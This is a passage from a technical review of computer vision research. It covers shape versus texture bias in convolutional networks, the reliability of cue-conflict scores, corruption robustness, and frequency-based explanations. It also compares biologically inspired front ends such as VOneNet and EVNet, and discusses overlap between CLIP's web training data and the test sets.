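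The comparison between texture and shape isn't quite fair, because the alterations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a bilateral filter nearly identical to the one in this comparison left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's accuracy more. The shuffle also adds false edges where squares meet, and modern training often includes augmentations such as blanking out square patches, which may make the network more tolerant of such edges.

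The shuffles are weaker tests of global shape than their names suggest. Burgert and colleagues call the 3 × 3 version global shape suppression, yet people kept 96.5% of their accuracy under it. When a photograph of a dog is cut into nine squares, one of them may still contain the whole head. Rearranging the parts of a silhouette reduced people's accuracy to 23%, because a silhouette contains no other cues. The squares are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. ResNet-50's large additional loss in the fine grid therefore suggests that it depends on structures too big for a 37-pixel square. These structures are much larger than fur or bark but smaller than most of the objects, which is close to what Baker and colleagues proposed.

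### What a shape-bias score measures

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question the shape-bias score, partly because it is a ratio. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same 80% shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score can rise because the network recognises more shapes or only because it recognises fewer textures.

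A second problem is that the score counts only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000. With all 1,000 allowed, the convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested recognised an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images. With only the 16 allowed, they recognised 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures. The shape bias calculated from these averages rises from roughly 16% to roughly 40%, although the networks and images are the same.

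Many of the images are also hard for people to make out. Kim and colleagues measured agreement among 88 participants with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Networks' per-category accuracy on the shape cue correlated with their accuracy on edge images but not on silhouettes. A high shape bias may therefore reflect the use of local edges, which Baker and colleagues did not dispute.

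Kim and colleagues made a replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, with 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. For each cue, the score depends on the position $r_i$ of the right label in the network's full ranking for image $i$:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}.$$

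A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Shape and texture are scored separately, so a network can do well or badly on both. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 has almost no bias toward either, with a texture share of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The new test measures something slightly different from the old one. It compares how well a network recognises clocks by shape with how well it recognises strawberries by texture, so its result depends on which categories the designers chose. Kim and colleagues also validate the test partly by checking that training methods have the effects they expected. Their results are better evidence that the old score was unstable than that networks have no preference for texture.

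### Shape bias without robustness

Geirhos and colleagues expected shape bias to make networks more robust, because noise, rain and snow distort textures more than shapes. Their results on ImageNet-C were mixed. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% and a mean corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. It did better on noise but much worse on blur, and its lower accuracy on clean images (60.2% against 76.1%) probably contributed to its overall error. Training on stylised images and ordinary photographs together reduced the error to 69.3.

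Stylised training both increases shape bias and makes the training images more varied. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet categories. One network trained first on edge maps (black-and-white images of an object's edges, extracted by another network), then on edge maps and photographs together. A second followed the same steps with stylised images instead of edge maps, and a third trained only on photographs.

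| Additional training images | Accuracy after 4 × 4 shuffle | Shape answers on 400 conflict images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 63 |
| Stylised photographs | 38.5% | 144 |
| Edge maps | 34.1% | 155 |

All the networks had classified the intact images correctly, so lower accuracy on the shuffled versions means more dependence on the arrangement of the squares. By both measures, edge maps increased the use of shape at least as much as stylised images did. But only stylised images considerably improved robustness to corruptions, while edge maps gave no consistent benefit.

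Mummadi and colleagues also stylised the edge maps and blended each one half-and-half with the original photograph. Training on these blends gave the highest robustness of the variants they tried, but much less shape bias than training on stylised edges alone. They conclude that stylised images improve robustness because they are varied, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. The experiment is small, but it varies the training images directly, so it is better evidence about cause than a correlation across existing networks.

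Such correlations can be misleading. The results in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) give a correlation of 0.77 between shape bias and relative robustness to noise across nine convolutional networks. But the networks range from VGG-11 to the far larger and more recent ConvNeXt L, and newer networks tend to be better at most things. When the architecture stays the same, the pattern can disappear. Gavrikov and Keuper, cited by Burgert and colleagues, found that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts generalisation.

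Adversarial training is a particularly clear counterexample. Kim and colleagues found that it raises cue-conflict shape bias more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape, yet Rusak and colleagues found that it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10 points. On REFINED-BIAS, adversarial training didn't improve the recognition of either shapes or textures, so the higher cue-conflict score seems to be an artefact of the cue-conflict test.

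The same doubt applies to fixed front ends. Piper and colleagues report that EVNet's front end raises ResNet-50's shape bias from 18.8% to 48.9% but doesn't improve its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The ratio may have risen because the network recognised fewer textures. For example, if a standard network gives 150 shape answers and 648 texture answers, its shape bias is 18.8%. If blurring in the front end cuts the texture answers to 157 and the shape answers stay at 150, the shape bias rises to 48.9%. Separate counts of shape and texture answers would show how much of EVNet's increase comes from fewer texture answers. Either way, a shape bias of 48.9% is little evidence that a network can recognise a drawing.

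### Changes that encourage larger structures

If networks rely too much on small pieces, one remedy is to have each unit take input from a larger region. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tested two ways to do this in ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. Both use dilation, which leaves gaps between the positions that a unit combines. With a dilation of 3, a 3 × 3 filter spans a 7 × 7 area with no extra weights.

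One version had dilated convolutions and was trained on ImageNet that way. The other was an ordinary trained network in which Sawada and colleagues changed only the max-pooling, a step that keeps the largest response in each small neighbourhood. They set its dilation to 2 and kept the convolutional weights unchanged. For each test set, they then trained a new final layer on examples of the same kind.

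| Network | Sketches | Silhouettes | Anime faces | Traffic signs | Textures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.5% | 92.9% | 70.8% | 84.7% | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Dilated convolutions | 57.6% | 95.0% | 75.1% | 85.8% | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Dilated max-pooling | 53.6% | 93.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 42.9% | 58.7% |

Dilated convolutions raised accuracy by 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but lowered it by 26.5 points on dog breeds, where fur texture matters. Dilated pooling raised accuracy by only half a point on silhouettes and lowered it by 0.9 on sketches.

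The weak effect of dilated pooling isn't surprising, because ResNeXt-50 has only one max-pooling layer, directly after the first convolution. Dilating it widens the input region of each unit in that layer from 11 to 15 pixels, and widens the region of every later unit by the same 4 pixels. That is far too little for the network to cover whole objects that it couldn't cover before. The 12.8-point loss on dog breeds suggests that dilation mainly disturbs fine detail.

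The standard network's score on silhouettes is more informative. The network reached 92.9% on 70 categories when only its last layer was trained on silhouettes, so the features it learned from photographs can distinguish many silhouettes. Like the retraining experiment of Singer and colleagues, this shows that useful information is present, but not that a network trained only on photographs will use it. It also doesn't show whether the last layer uses whole outlines or distinctive pieces of them.

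Larger gains in shape bias have come from training on images whose individual pieces reveal almost nothing about the object. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) describes networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs together with versions broken into short line segments or separate dots. A single dot looks the same in a picture of a camel as in one of a violin, so only the positions of the dots distinguish the two. These networks reached a higher shape bias than a network trained on stylised images. Training on unbroken contours alone had little or no effect, perhaps because an unbroken contour still contains pieces, such as a hump or a scroll, that identify the object on their own.

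The result supports the view that standard networks fail to link the pieces of a contour, but it is evidence against Baker and colleagues' suspicion that training can't change this. Cue-conflict scores seem to follow local edges more than silhouettes, so rearranged parts or visual anagrams would be a better test of whether these networks have learned to use the whole shape.

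## Which part of a fixed front end produces the gains

Fixed front ends raised accuracy on noisy photographs and, in the smaller tests, on drawings, but each one changes a network in several ways at once. VOneNet, for example, removes the finest detail, splits the image by orientation, discards some information about position and adds internal noise. Sceptics can argue that only the removal of fine detail matters. If so, the filters just trade errors at one spatial frequency for errors at another, and a simple blur should work as well as a model of V1.

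### A trade between spatial frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, give the most detailed version of this account. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped waves, each with its own frequency and orientation. Yin and colleagues applied it to the difference between a corrupted image $C(X)$ and the original $X$, and calculated how much of the difference's energy lies at high frequencies:

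$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2},$$

where $H$ is a high-pass filter. The share is large for pixel noise and small for fog and reduced contrast. Blur also counts as a high-frequency corruption, because it removes fine detail.

They then measured which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to, by adding a single wave $U_{i,j}$ to each test image:

$$\tilde X=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

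Here $r$ is randomly 1 or −1 and $v$ sets the strength. On ImageNet the waves changed the pixels by about 0.07 (root mean square), yet some cut accuracy below 30%. A normally trained network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

If this account is right, anything that makes a network rely on low frequencies should improve its accuracy on noisy or blurred images and reduce it on foggy or low-contrast ones. Yin and colleagues tested this by using a plain low-pass filter as the front end of an ordinary ResNet-50. The filter keeps the lowest 45 × 45 of the image's 224 × 224 frequencies, which removes stripes less than about 10 pixels apart. A high-pass version removes only the lowest frequencies. The table also includes two networks without a filter,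 one trained with Gaussian noise and the other with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image operations.

| Test images | Standard | Low-pass | High-pass | Gaussian noise training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Pixelation | 58.3% | 67.9% | 52.4% | 61.7% | 68.1% |
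| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

The low-pass results look a lot like VOneNet's. Both front ends gain 4 to 7 points on noise and 10 or more on frosted glass and pixelation, and both lose about 10 on low contrast and 13 to 17 on fog. Even the overall exchange is similar, since the low-pass filter costs 5.4 points on clean images for a gain of 1.5 on corrupted ones. A filter with no orientations, no cell types and no internal noise thus reproduces most of the pattern. (JPEG compression is an exception. VOneNet improved on it, but the low-pass filter lost 9 points.)

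AutoAugment improved accuracy on noise, blur, fog and low contrast together, so gains on some corruptions don't have to come with losses on others. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) likewise distinguishes augmentation aimed at one kind of corruption, which suffers from this trade-off, from mixtures that cover low, middle and high frequencies.

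### Where the frequency account fails

Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog made a network worse at classifying foggy images, which suggests that frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues matched the noise's strength to the fog corruption's at every frequency, then trained the network on CIFAR-10 photographs with the noise added. Accuracy on foggy images, averaged over the five severities, fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, even though the network became more resistant to low-frequency waves.

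Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as the less obvious problem. Another possible reason is that fog, unlike random noise, lightens the scene and lowers its contrast in a fairly regular way, which a spectrum of strengths doesn't record.

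The classification of low contrast as a low-frequency corruption is also a little misleading. Reducing contrast to a fraction $c$ changes the image by

$$C(X)-X=-(1-c)(X-\bar X),$$

where $\bar X$ is the average brightness. The difference is a faint negative of the photograph, so its energy is mostly at low frequencies, as the photograph's is. But every wave in the picture shrinks by the same factor. A network that relies on coarse stripes loses no more of its signal than one that relies on fine stripes, so its extra errors need some other explanation.

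The frequency account doesn't fully explain the results on snow either. EVNet lost accuracy on the weather group, which includes snow, frost and fog, whereas the plain low-pass filter slightly improved accuracy on snowy CIFAR-10 photographs, from 85.1% to 86.9%. The ImageNet version of the test didn't include snow or frost. The account correctly predicts how a low-pass filter affects accuracy on noise, blur and fog, but it doesn't explain all the weather losses of the biological front ends.

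### How much pixel noise a blur removes

The formula given earlier for the noise that survives a Gaussian blur follows from the way variances add. If the noise $n_k$ is independent at each pixel and has standard deviation $s$, its weighted average $\sum_k G_k n_k$ has variance $s^2\sum_k G_k^2$. For a blur of width $\sigma$,

$$\sum_k G_k^2\approx\iint G(x,y)^2\,dx\,dy=\frac{1}{4\pi\sigma^2},$$

so the standard deviation falls to

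$$\frac{s}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

That leaves 28% of the noise at $\sigma=1$ and 3.5% at $\sigma=8$.

This matters for the Bristol study, in which Evans, Malhotra and Bowers compared their Gabor filters with a low-pass front end made of fixed Gaussian blurs. The comparison is not a direct test of whether blur alone is enough, because one of the low-pass channels had $\sigma=1$. For stripes 24 pixels apart, that channel has a signal-to-noise ratio of about $3.4A/s$, where $A$ is the stripes' amplitude, compared with $20A/s$ for the Gabor filter with an 8-pixel envelope. Later layers could have relied on coarser channels instead, but they were trained on clean photographs, where the finest channel carries the most information and no noise.

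An advantage of the Gabor filters over this control under noise could therefore come entirely from their size. The control is also weak for silhouettes and line drawings, because a blur with $\sigma=1$ hardly alters an enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph and leaves the low-pass network nearly all the detail that an end-to-end network has. A fairer control would use only blurs about as wide as the Gabor envelopes.

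The noise also gave large filters an advantage, because it was much finer than the finest stripes in the enlarged pictures, which are 14 pixels apart. The table shows what would change if one added the noise to the small photograph before enlarging it, assuming that the enlargement adds no finer detail.

| Width of blur | Noise left, added after enlargement | Noise left, added before enlargement | Contrast left in 14-pixel stripes |
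|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 28% | 94% | 90% |
| 2 pixels | 14% | 79% | 67% |
| 4 pixels | 7% | 49% | 20% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 25% | 0.2% |

Noise added before enlargement has the same frequencies as the picture, so a filter can't remove one without the other. An 8-pixel blur would leave seven times as much noise as it did in the Bristol arrangement. Gabor filters would probably have a smaller advantage on noisy images in such a test.

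Noise removal can achieve little by itself. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter keeps only $(45/224)^2$, or 4%, of the power of independent pixel noise. This leaves 20% of the noise's standard deviation, the same as a blur of 1.4 pixels. Yet accuracy on the three noise corruptions rose by only 4 to 6 points, compared with about 25 points for training on Gaussian noise. The remaining noise is at low and middle frequencies, and a network trained on clean photographs is still sensitive to most of those.

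None of these calculations explains the 20 to 35 points gained on clean silhouettes, contours and line drawings. For drawings, the better evidence on filter shape is still the PACS experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which fixed Gabor filters did better than other fixed filters.

### Removing parts of VOneNet

Dapello and colleagues made six altered versions of VOneNet and trained each on ImageNet three times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the unaltered VOneNet.

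| Change to the front end | Clean | ImageNet-C | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal noise removed | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |
| High-frequency filters removed | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
| Low-frequency filters removed | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Complex cells removed | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| Simple cells removed | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| Filter properties drawn uniformly | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Dapello and colleagues conclude that all the components work together to improve robustness. That holds for their combined score, half of which comes from adversarial images, but on ImageNet-C alone, three of the six changes to the front end improved the network. The unaltered front end leads a standard ResNet-50 by only 1.2 points, and removing the high-frequency filters more than doubles that lead.

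The high-frequency filters are those above 2 cycles per degree (wavelengths shorter than 14 pixels). Dapello and colleagues found that removing them improved robustness, particularly to noise and blur, as the frequency account predicts, but reduced accuracy on clean images. The version most accurate on corrupted images was therefore not the one closest to V1.

Most of the adversarial gain depends on the internal noise, but the noise can't produce it alone. When Dapello and colleagues added the same noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50, the combined score improved less than half as much as it did with VOneNet. VOneNet kept more than half of its adversarial gain when they switched the noise off after training, so the noise must also have changed what the later layers learned.

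#### The same removals on smaller images

The effect of internal noise on corrupted images is more complicated than the 1.5-point change suggests. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions* (2021), Baidya, Dapello and colleagues repeated the removals on Tiny ImageNet with a ResNet-18 back end and reported results for each corruption separately. The noise, blur and overall figures below are averages of those results.

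| Front end | Clean | Noise | Blur | Fog | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ResNet-18) | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% | 22.8% | 23.2% |
| Full V1 model | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 17.7% | 24.5% |
| Without internal noise | 56.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 22.4% | 24.1% |
| Low frequencies only | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 13.9% | 27.3% |
| Middle frequencies only | 49.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 19.5% | 30.0% |
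| High frequencies only | 54.6% | 26.2% | 16.6% | 18.1% | 22.8% |
| Simple cells only | 52.8% | 32.0% | 21.6% | 18.8% | 26.4% |
| Complex cells only | 47.9% | 24.3% | 14.7% | 13.8% | 19.2% |

The full V1 model gained 7.7 points on noisy images, but only 2.6 points without the internal noise. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from training with noise inside the network, which is closer to data augmentation than to an architectural prior. The same noise lowered performance on fog by nearly 5 points. These effects almost cancel out overall, which may be why removing the noise lowered the average slightly here and raised it slightly in the ImageNet study.

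The fog results suggest that internal noise is a more likely cause of VOneNet's weather losses than its reliance on low frequencies. Removing the noise raised the share of clean accuracy that the full model kept on fog from 34% to 40%, slightly above the standard network's 39%. If reliance on low frequencies were the main cause, a bank with only high-frequency filters should handle fog best, but it kept 33%, while the low-frequency bank kept 36%. A plain low-pass filter can still produce a similar loss without internal noise.

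Filter frequency, however, explains the results for blur very well. The low-frequency and middle-frequency banks score more than 31% on blurred images, against 17% for the high-frequency bank, because blur removes fine detail that these two banks already exclude. The loss in clean accuracy depends on how coarse the filters are relative to the image. Tiny ImageNet images span 2 degrees in this model, so the low-frequency bank contains no more than four cycles per image, and clean accuracy drops to 39%. In the ImageNet version, images span 8 degrees, so the same limit in cycles per degree allows 16 cycles per image, and clean accuracy drops by less than 5 points.

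#### Simple and complex cells

Both studies found that simple cells help with corrupted images and complex cells do not. One reason may be the way each type responds to pure noise. If noise makes a Gabor filter's output fluctuate with standard deviation $s$, the average response of a simple cell, which sets negative values to zero, is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or $0.40s$. A complex cell combines the squares of two such outputs, and its average response is

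$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,s\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\approx0.89s.$$

Noise therefore produces more than twice as much false activity in complex cells as in simple cells, and complex cells respond to a real edge at most 71% as strongly.

Complex cells also ignore polarity, which is whether an edge goes from dark to light or the reverse. This helped the two-stage Bristol front end with inverted line drawings, but polarity seems to be useful for photographs. Without its simple cells, which detect polarity, VOneNet scored 35.2% on ImageNet-C, below the 38.8% of a standard ResNet-50.

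### Removing parts of EVNet

Piper and colleagues removed the parts of EVNet one at a time and trained each version twice. The adversarial column uses only the weaker attacks. "Renditions" is the average over the five sets of cartoons, drawings and other renditions.

| Part removed | Clean | ImageNet-C | Renditions | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 41.9% | 38.1% | 53.8% |
| P cells (colour pathway) | 60.7% | 34.9% | 33.6% | 46.7% |
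| M cells (brightness pathway) | 70.3% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| Light adaptation | 69.8% | 40.4% | 37.4% | 55.1% |
| Contrast normalisation | 70.7% | 41.7% | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Noise in the retinal stages | 72.6% | 41.9% | 37.4% | 48.5% |
| V1 stage | 71.6% | 42.7% | 38.2% | 51.8% |

Removing EVNet's V1 stage, which contains its fixed Gabor filters and complex cells, raises its accuracy by 0.8 points on corrupted images and 1.1 points on clean ones. EVNet's advantage over a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C must therefore come from its model of the retina and thalamus. This is strong evidence that orientation filters aren't needed for such gains, although the trained layers after the front end can still learn their own.

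Removing the M cells or the contrast normalisation made almost no difference to any of the four scores, although Piper and colleagues found that both were important for matching V1's response properties. A feature can therefore make a front end much more like V1 without making it noticeably more robust.

The P cells are clearly essential, but removing them takes away three of the four channels and all the colour, so the result doesn't show what the pathway contributes beyond the information in those channels. The pathway's slight blur also reduces noise, but none of the versions removes the blur and keeps the colour channels. Such a version, or an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same slight blur in front, would test the sceptical account more directly than any of the removals in the table.

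Removing the P cells also greatly increased shape bias but lowered accuracy on renditions by 4.5 points. Here too, a higher shape bias didn't mean better recognition of drawings.

### Filters drawn from real cells

In a 2020 comparison, replacing VOneNet's measured V1 distributions with uniform ones over the same ranges lowered its ImageNet-C score by 1.1 points. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) repeated the comparison and reported a loss of 8.72%. The second effect looks far larger, but it is a relative loss, while the first is a difference in points.

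The results conflict partly because some are given in percentage points and others as relative changes. A loss of 1.1 points from 40.0% is a relative loss of 2.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy on corrupted images is much lower, a relative change of 8.72% is only 2.1 points.

| | Dapello and colleagues | Barbulescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, 224 pixels | Tiny ImageNet, 64 pixels |
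| Back end | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Internal noise | Yes | No |
| Wavelengths of the filters | 5 to 56 pixels | 3 to 64 pixels |
| Training runs | 3 | 4 |
| Corruptions, standard network | 38.8% | 22.1% |
| Corruptions, V1 distributions | 40.0% | 23.9% |
| Corruptions, uniform distributions | 38.9% | 21.8% |

In both studies, the front end with uniform distributions does about as well on corrupted images as no front end. The two results are closer than they appear from the headline figures, and the remaining one-point difference could come from any of the changes in design.

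The range of filters could plausibly explain the gains. In the 2023 study, the envelope's standard deviation could be as small as a tenth of a wavelength, and the shortest wavelength was under 3 pixels. With uniform and independent sampling, some filters combine these extremes, giving an envelope with a standard deviation of only 0.3 pixels. These filters respond to little more than a single pixel's width, so they average away hardly any noise. In real V1 cells, size and preferred frequency are correlated, and the filters drawn from the V1 data did not include this combination.

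Barbulescu and colleagues argue that their V1 version is not just a low-pass filter, because both versions contain similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the V1 version is slightly better on clean images (56.6% against 55.7%). But the number of filters doesn't determine how much the later layers depend on them. To estimate this, they multiplied the number of filters in each group by their average response and by the average size of the next layer's weights on them. Filters for very high frequencies had a disproportionate influence in the uniform version, and the influence shifted towards somewhat lower frequencies in the V1 version.

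This shift can't fully explain the gains, because the V1 version did better than the uniform one on all 15 corruptions. It gained 3.4 points on snow, 3.1 on changed brightness and 4.2 on JPEG compression, each more than the average gain on noise. A varied but realistic combination of filter sizes may give the later layers more useful input.

The title's claim that a match to V1 is necessary is still too strong. In similar networks by Baidya and colleagues, restricting the filters to middle frequencies made them less like V1 as a whole but raised accuracy on corrupted images from 24.5% to 30.0%. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that V1's distribution is better than a uniform one over the same range.

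### Ensembles of V1 variants

Each version of the front end handles different corruptions well, so Baidya and colleagues trained a separate network with each of eight versions and averaged the networks' scores for each category. As controls, they averaged the scores of eight standard VOneNets and, separately, of eight standard ResNet-18s. The networks in each control group differed only in their random initialization.

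| Network | Clean | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 23.2% |
| Eight ResNet-18s | 62.9% | 25.3% |
| One VOneNet | 52.3% | 24.5% |
| Eight identical VOneNets | 56.8% | 27.9% |
| Eight different V1 variants | 59.3% | 31.0% |
| One network with middle frequencies only | 49.3% | 30.0% |

Baidya and colleagues report a 38% improvement over ResNet-18, which is the relative gain averaged over the four groups of corruptions. Accuracy itself rises by 7.8 points. Averaging eight ordinary networks adds only 2.2 points, so the usual benefit of averaging explains only part of the gain. Combining different variants also beats combining eight copies of the same variant by 3 points.

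The single network with middle-frequency filters comes within a point of the whole ensemble on corrupted images, with an eighth of the computation. Combining the variants mainly helps on clean images, where it recovers 10 points of accuracy. This shows that robustness doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy that much. A network with access to several bands can use fine detail when it is intact and coarse structure when it isn't. The ensemble is still weak on low-contrast images, where it scored 8.3%, compared with 10.5% for one ResNet-18.

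Baidya and colleagues also trained single networks to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. This hardly helped an ordinary ResNet-18 or a standard VOneNet. A VOneNet without internal noise improved on all four groups of corruptions, with a relative gain of 13% over ResNet-18, while keeping 98% of its clean accuracy. The V1 filters evidently helped, but the internal noise limited the benefit of this training.

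### Fixed and learnable Gabor filters

A front end can also keep the Gabor shape and let training choose the parameters. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to the first three convolutional layers of several networks with filters of the form

$$G=e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2)}\cos(\lambda x'+\psi).$$

The coordinates $x'$ and $y'$ rotate with the filter's orientation. In this formula, unlike the earlier one, a larger $\sigma$ means a narrower filter and $\lambda$ is a frequency. Training adjusts $\sigma$, $\gamma$, $\lambda$, $\psi$ and the filters' overall strength, while the orientations stay evenly spaced.

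Pérez and colleagues report that Gabor filters consistently improve accuracy under adversarial attack on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR photographs, with little loss on clean images. They also cite work by Alekseev and Bobe in which AlexNet reached its usual ImageNet accuracy with Gabor filters in its first layer. The Gabor shape therefore need not reduce accuracy on clean images by much.

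Adversarial gains are a poor guide to noise, however, as a second part of the method shows. Pérez and colleagues derived a limit on how much a Gabor filter can amplify a change in its input:

$$L=\big(1+|X'|e^{-\sigma^2m_*^2}\big)\big(1+|Y'|e^{-\sigma^2\gamma^2n_*^2}\big).$$

Here $|X'|$ and $|Y'|$ are the numbers of non-zero positions along the filter's two axes, and $m_*$ and $n_*$ are the smallest non-zero distances from its centre. For an upright 5 × 5 filter with $\gamma=1$, $L$ falls from 6.1 at $\sigma=1$ to 1.2 at $\sigma=2$. They therefore added the term $-\beta\sum_i\sigma_i^2$ to the loss to encourage large values of $\sigma$, which further improved resistance to attack.

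As $\sigma$ grows, the filter shrinks towards a single pixel. This limits the damage from a small, carefully chosen change to the image, but a one-pixel filter can't average out independent noise. The filter that best resists attacks may therefore be among the worst for noisy photographs, but Pérez and colleagues did not test common corruptions.

Kang and colleagues found that fixed Gabor filters did better on sketches than learnable ones with the same starting values. It is unclear whether this also holds for corrupted photographs. Piper and colleagues suggest starting from biological filters and letting training adjust them, but leave this to future work. A direct test would be to train networks with fixed and learnable versions of the same Gabor bank, with the same internal noise, and compare them on ImageNet-C.

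### Bottlenecks and internal noise without V1 filters

Biological vision is also more limited than a standard network in how much it can transmit and store. Tsvetkov, Malhotra and Evans (2020), in *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn*, tested three such limits: a narrow bottleneck, internal noise and sigmoid activations, which level off for strong inputs. They aimed to stop networks from memorising images of random pixels, which standard networks do easily, without much loss of performance on natural images.

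Internal noise reliably reduced this memorisation, a bottleneck had little effect, and all three limits together reduced it most. But when Tsvetkov and colleagues tested whether the limits also made internal representations more robust, none consistently improved generalisation. Memorising noise and failing on new kinds of image are apparently separate problems. The result also makes it less likely that the optic-nerve bottleneck of Lindsey and others would be enough to make a network robust.

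A larger 2023 study by Tsvetkov, Malhotra and colleagues, *The role of capacity constraints in Convolutional Neural Networks*, confirmed that people are extremely poor at learning even a few random patterns. The researchers attribute the difference between people and networks to the networks' excess capacity, but describe the capacity limits tested so far as "only a small step" towards human-like performance.

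## Whether the tests still lie outside the training data of large models

Nearly all the networks described so far were trained on ImageNet or a smaller dataset. Since 2021, the strongest image models have been trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, usually with their captions. These collections include sketches, clip art, silhouettes and badly degraded photographs. If a model trained on them scores well on ImageNet-Sketch, it may have generalised from photographs to drawings or simply been trained on many drawings.

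The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million pairs of images and captions. It consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and the other turns a text $t$ into a vector $g(t)$. Training moves each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a short text $t_c$ for every category $c$, such as "a photo of a violin", and takes the category whose vector points in the most similar direction:

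$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g(t_c)\big).$$

Researchers who want to control the training data usually retrain CLIP on LAION-400M, an open collection of about the same size.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many of LAION's images are "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings and graphics. Of the 200 million images left after duplicates are removed, it puts the share at 7.9 to 13.9%, or 16 to 28 million images, depending on how strictly one counts. By the same method, it estimates that renditions make up 0.4 to 1.2% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 to 15,000 images.

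Some of these pictures are nearly the same as the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet. Corrupted photographs are also common in LAION. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched it for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression.

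### People and 52 models on 17 tests

The broadest comparison of models with people dates from 2021, when web-scale models were new. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, using the 16 categories and brief viewing times of the Tübingen group's 2018 study.

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, low contrast, high-pass filtering and rotation. People were still more accurate on sketches, silhouettes, edge images, blurred images and images that pair one object's shape with another's texture. So by 2021 some models without fixed filters had overtaken people on noise, but pictures that show mainly shape remained difficult for models.

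The table gives average accuracy over the 17 sets for some of the models. The last column measures whether a model fails on the same images as people do.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
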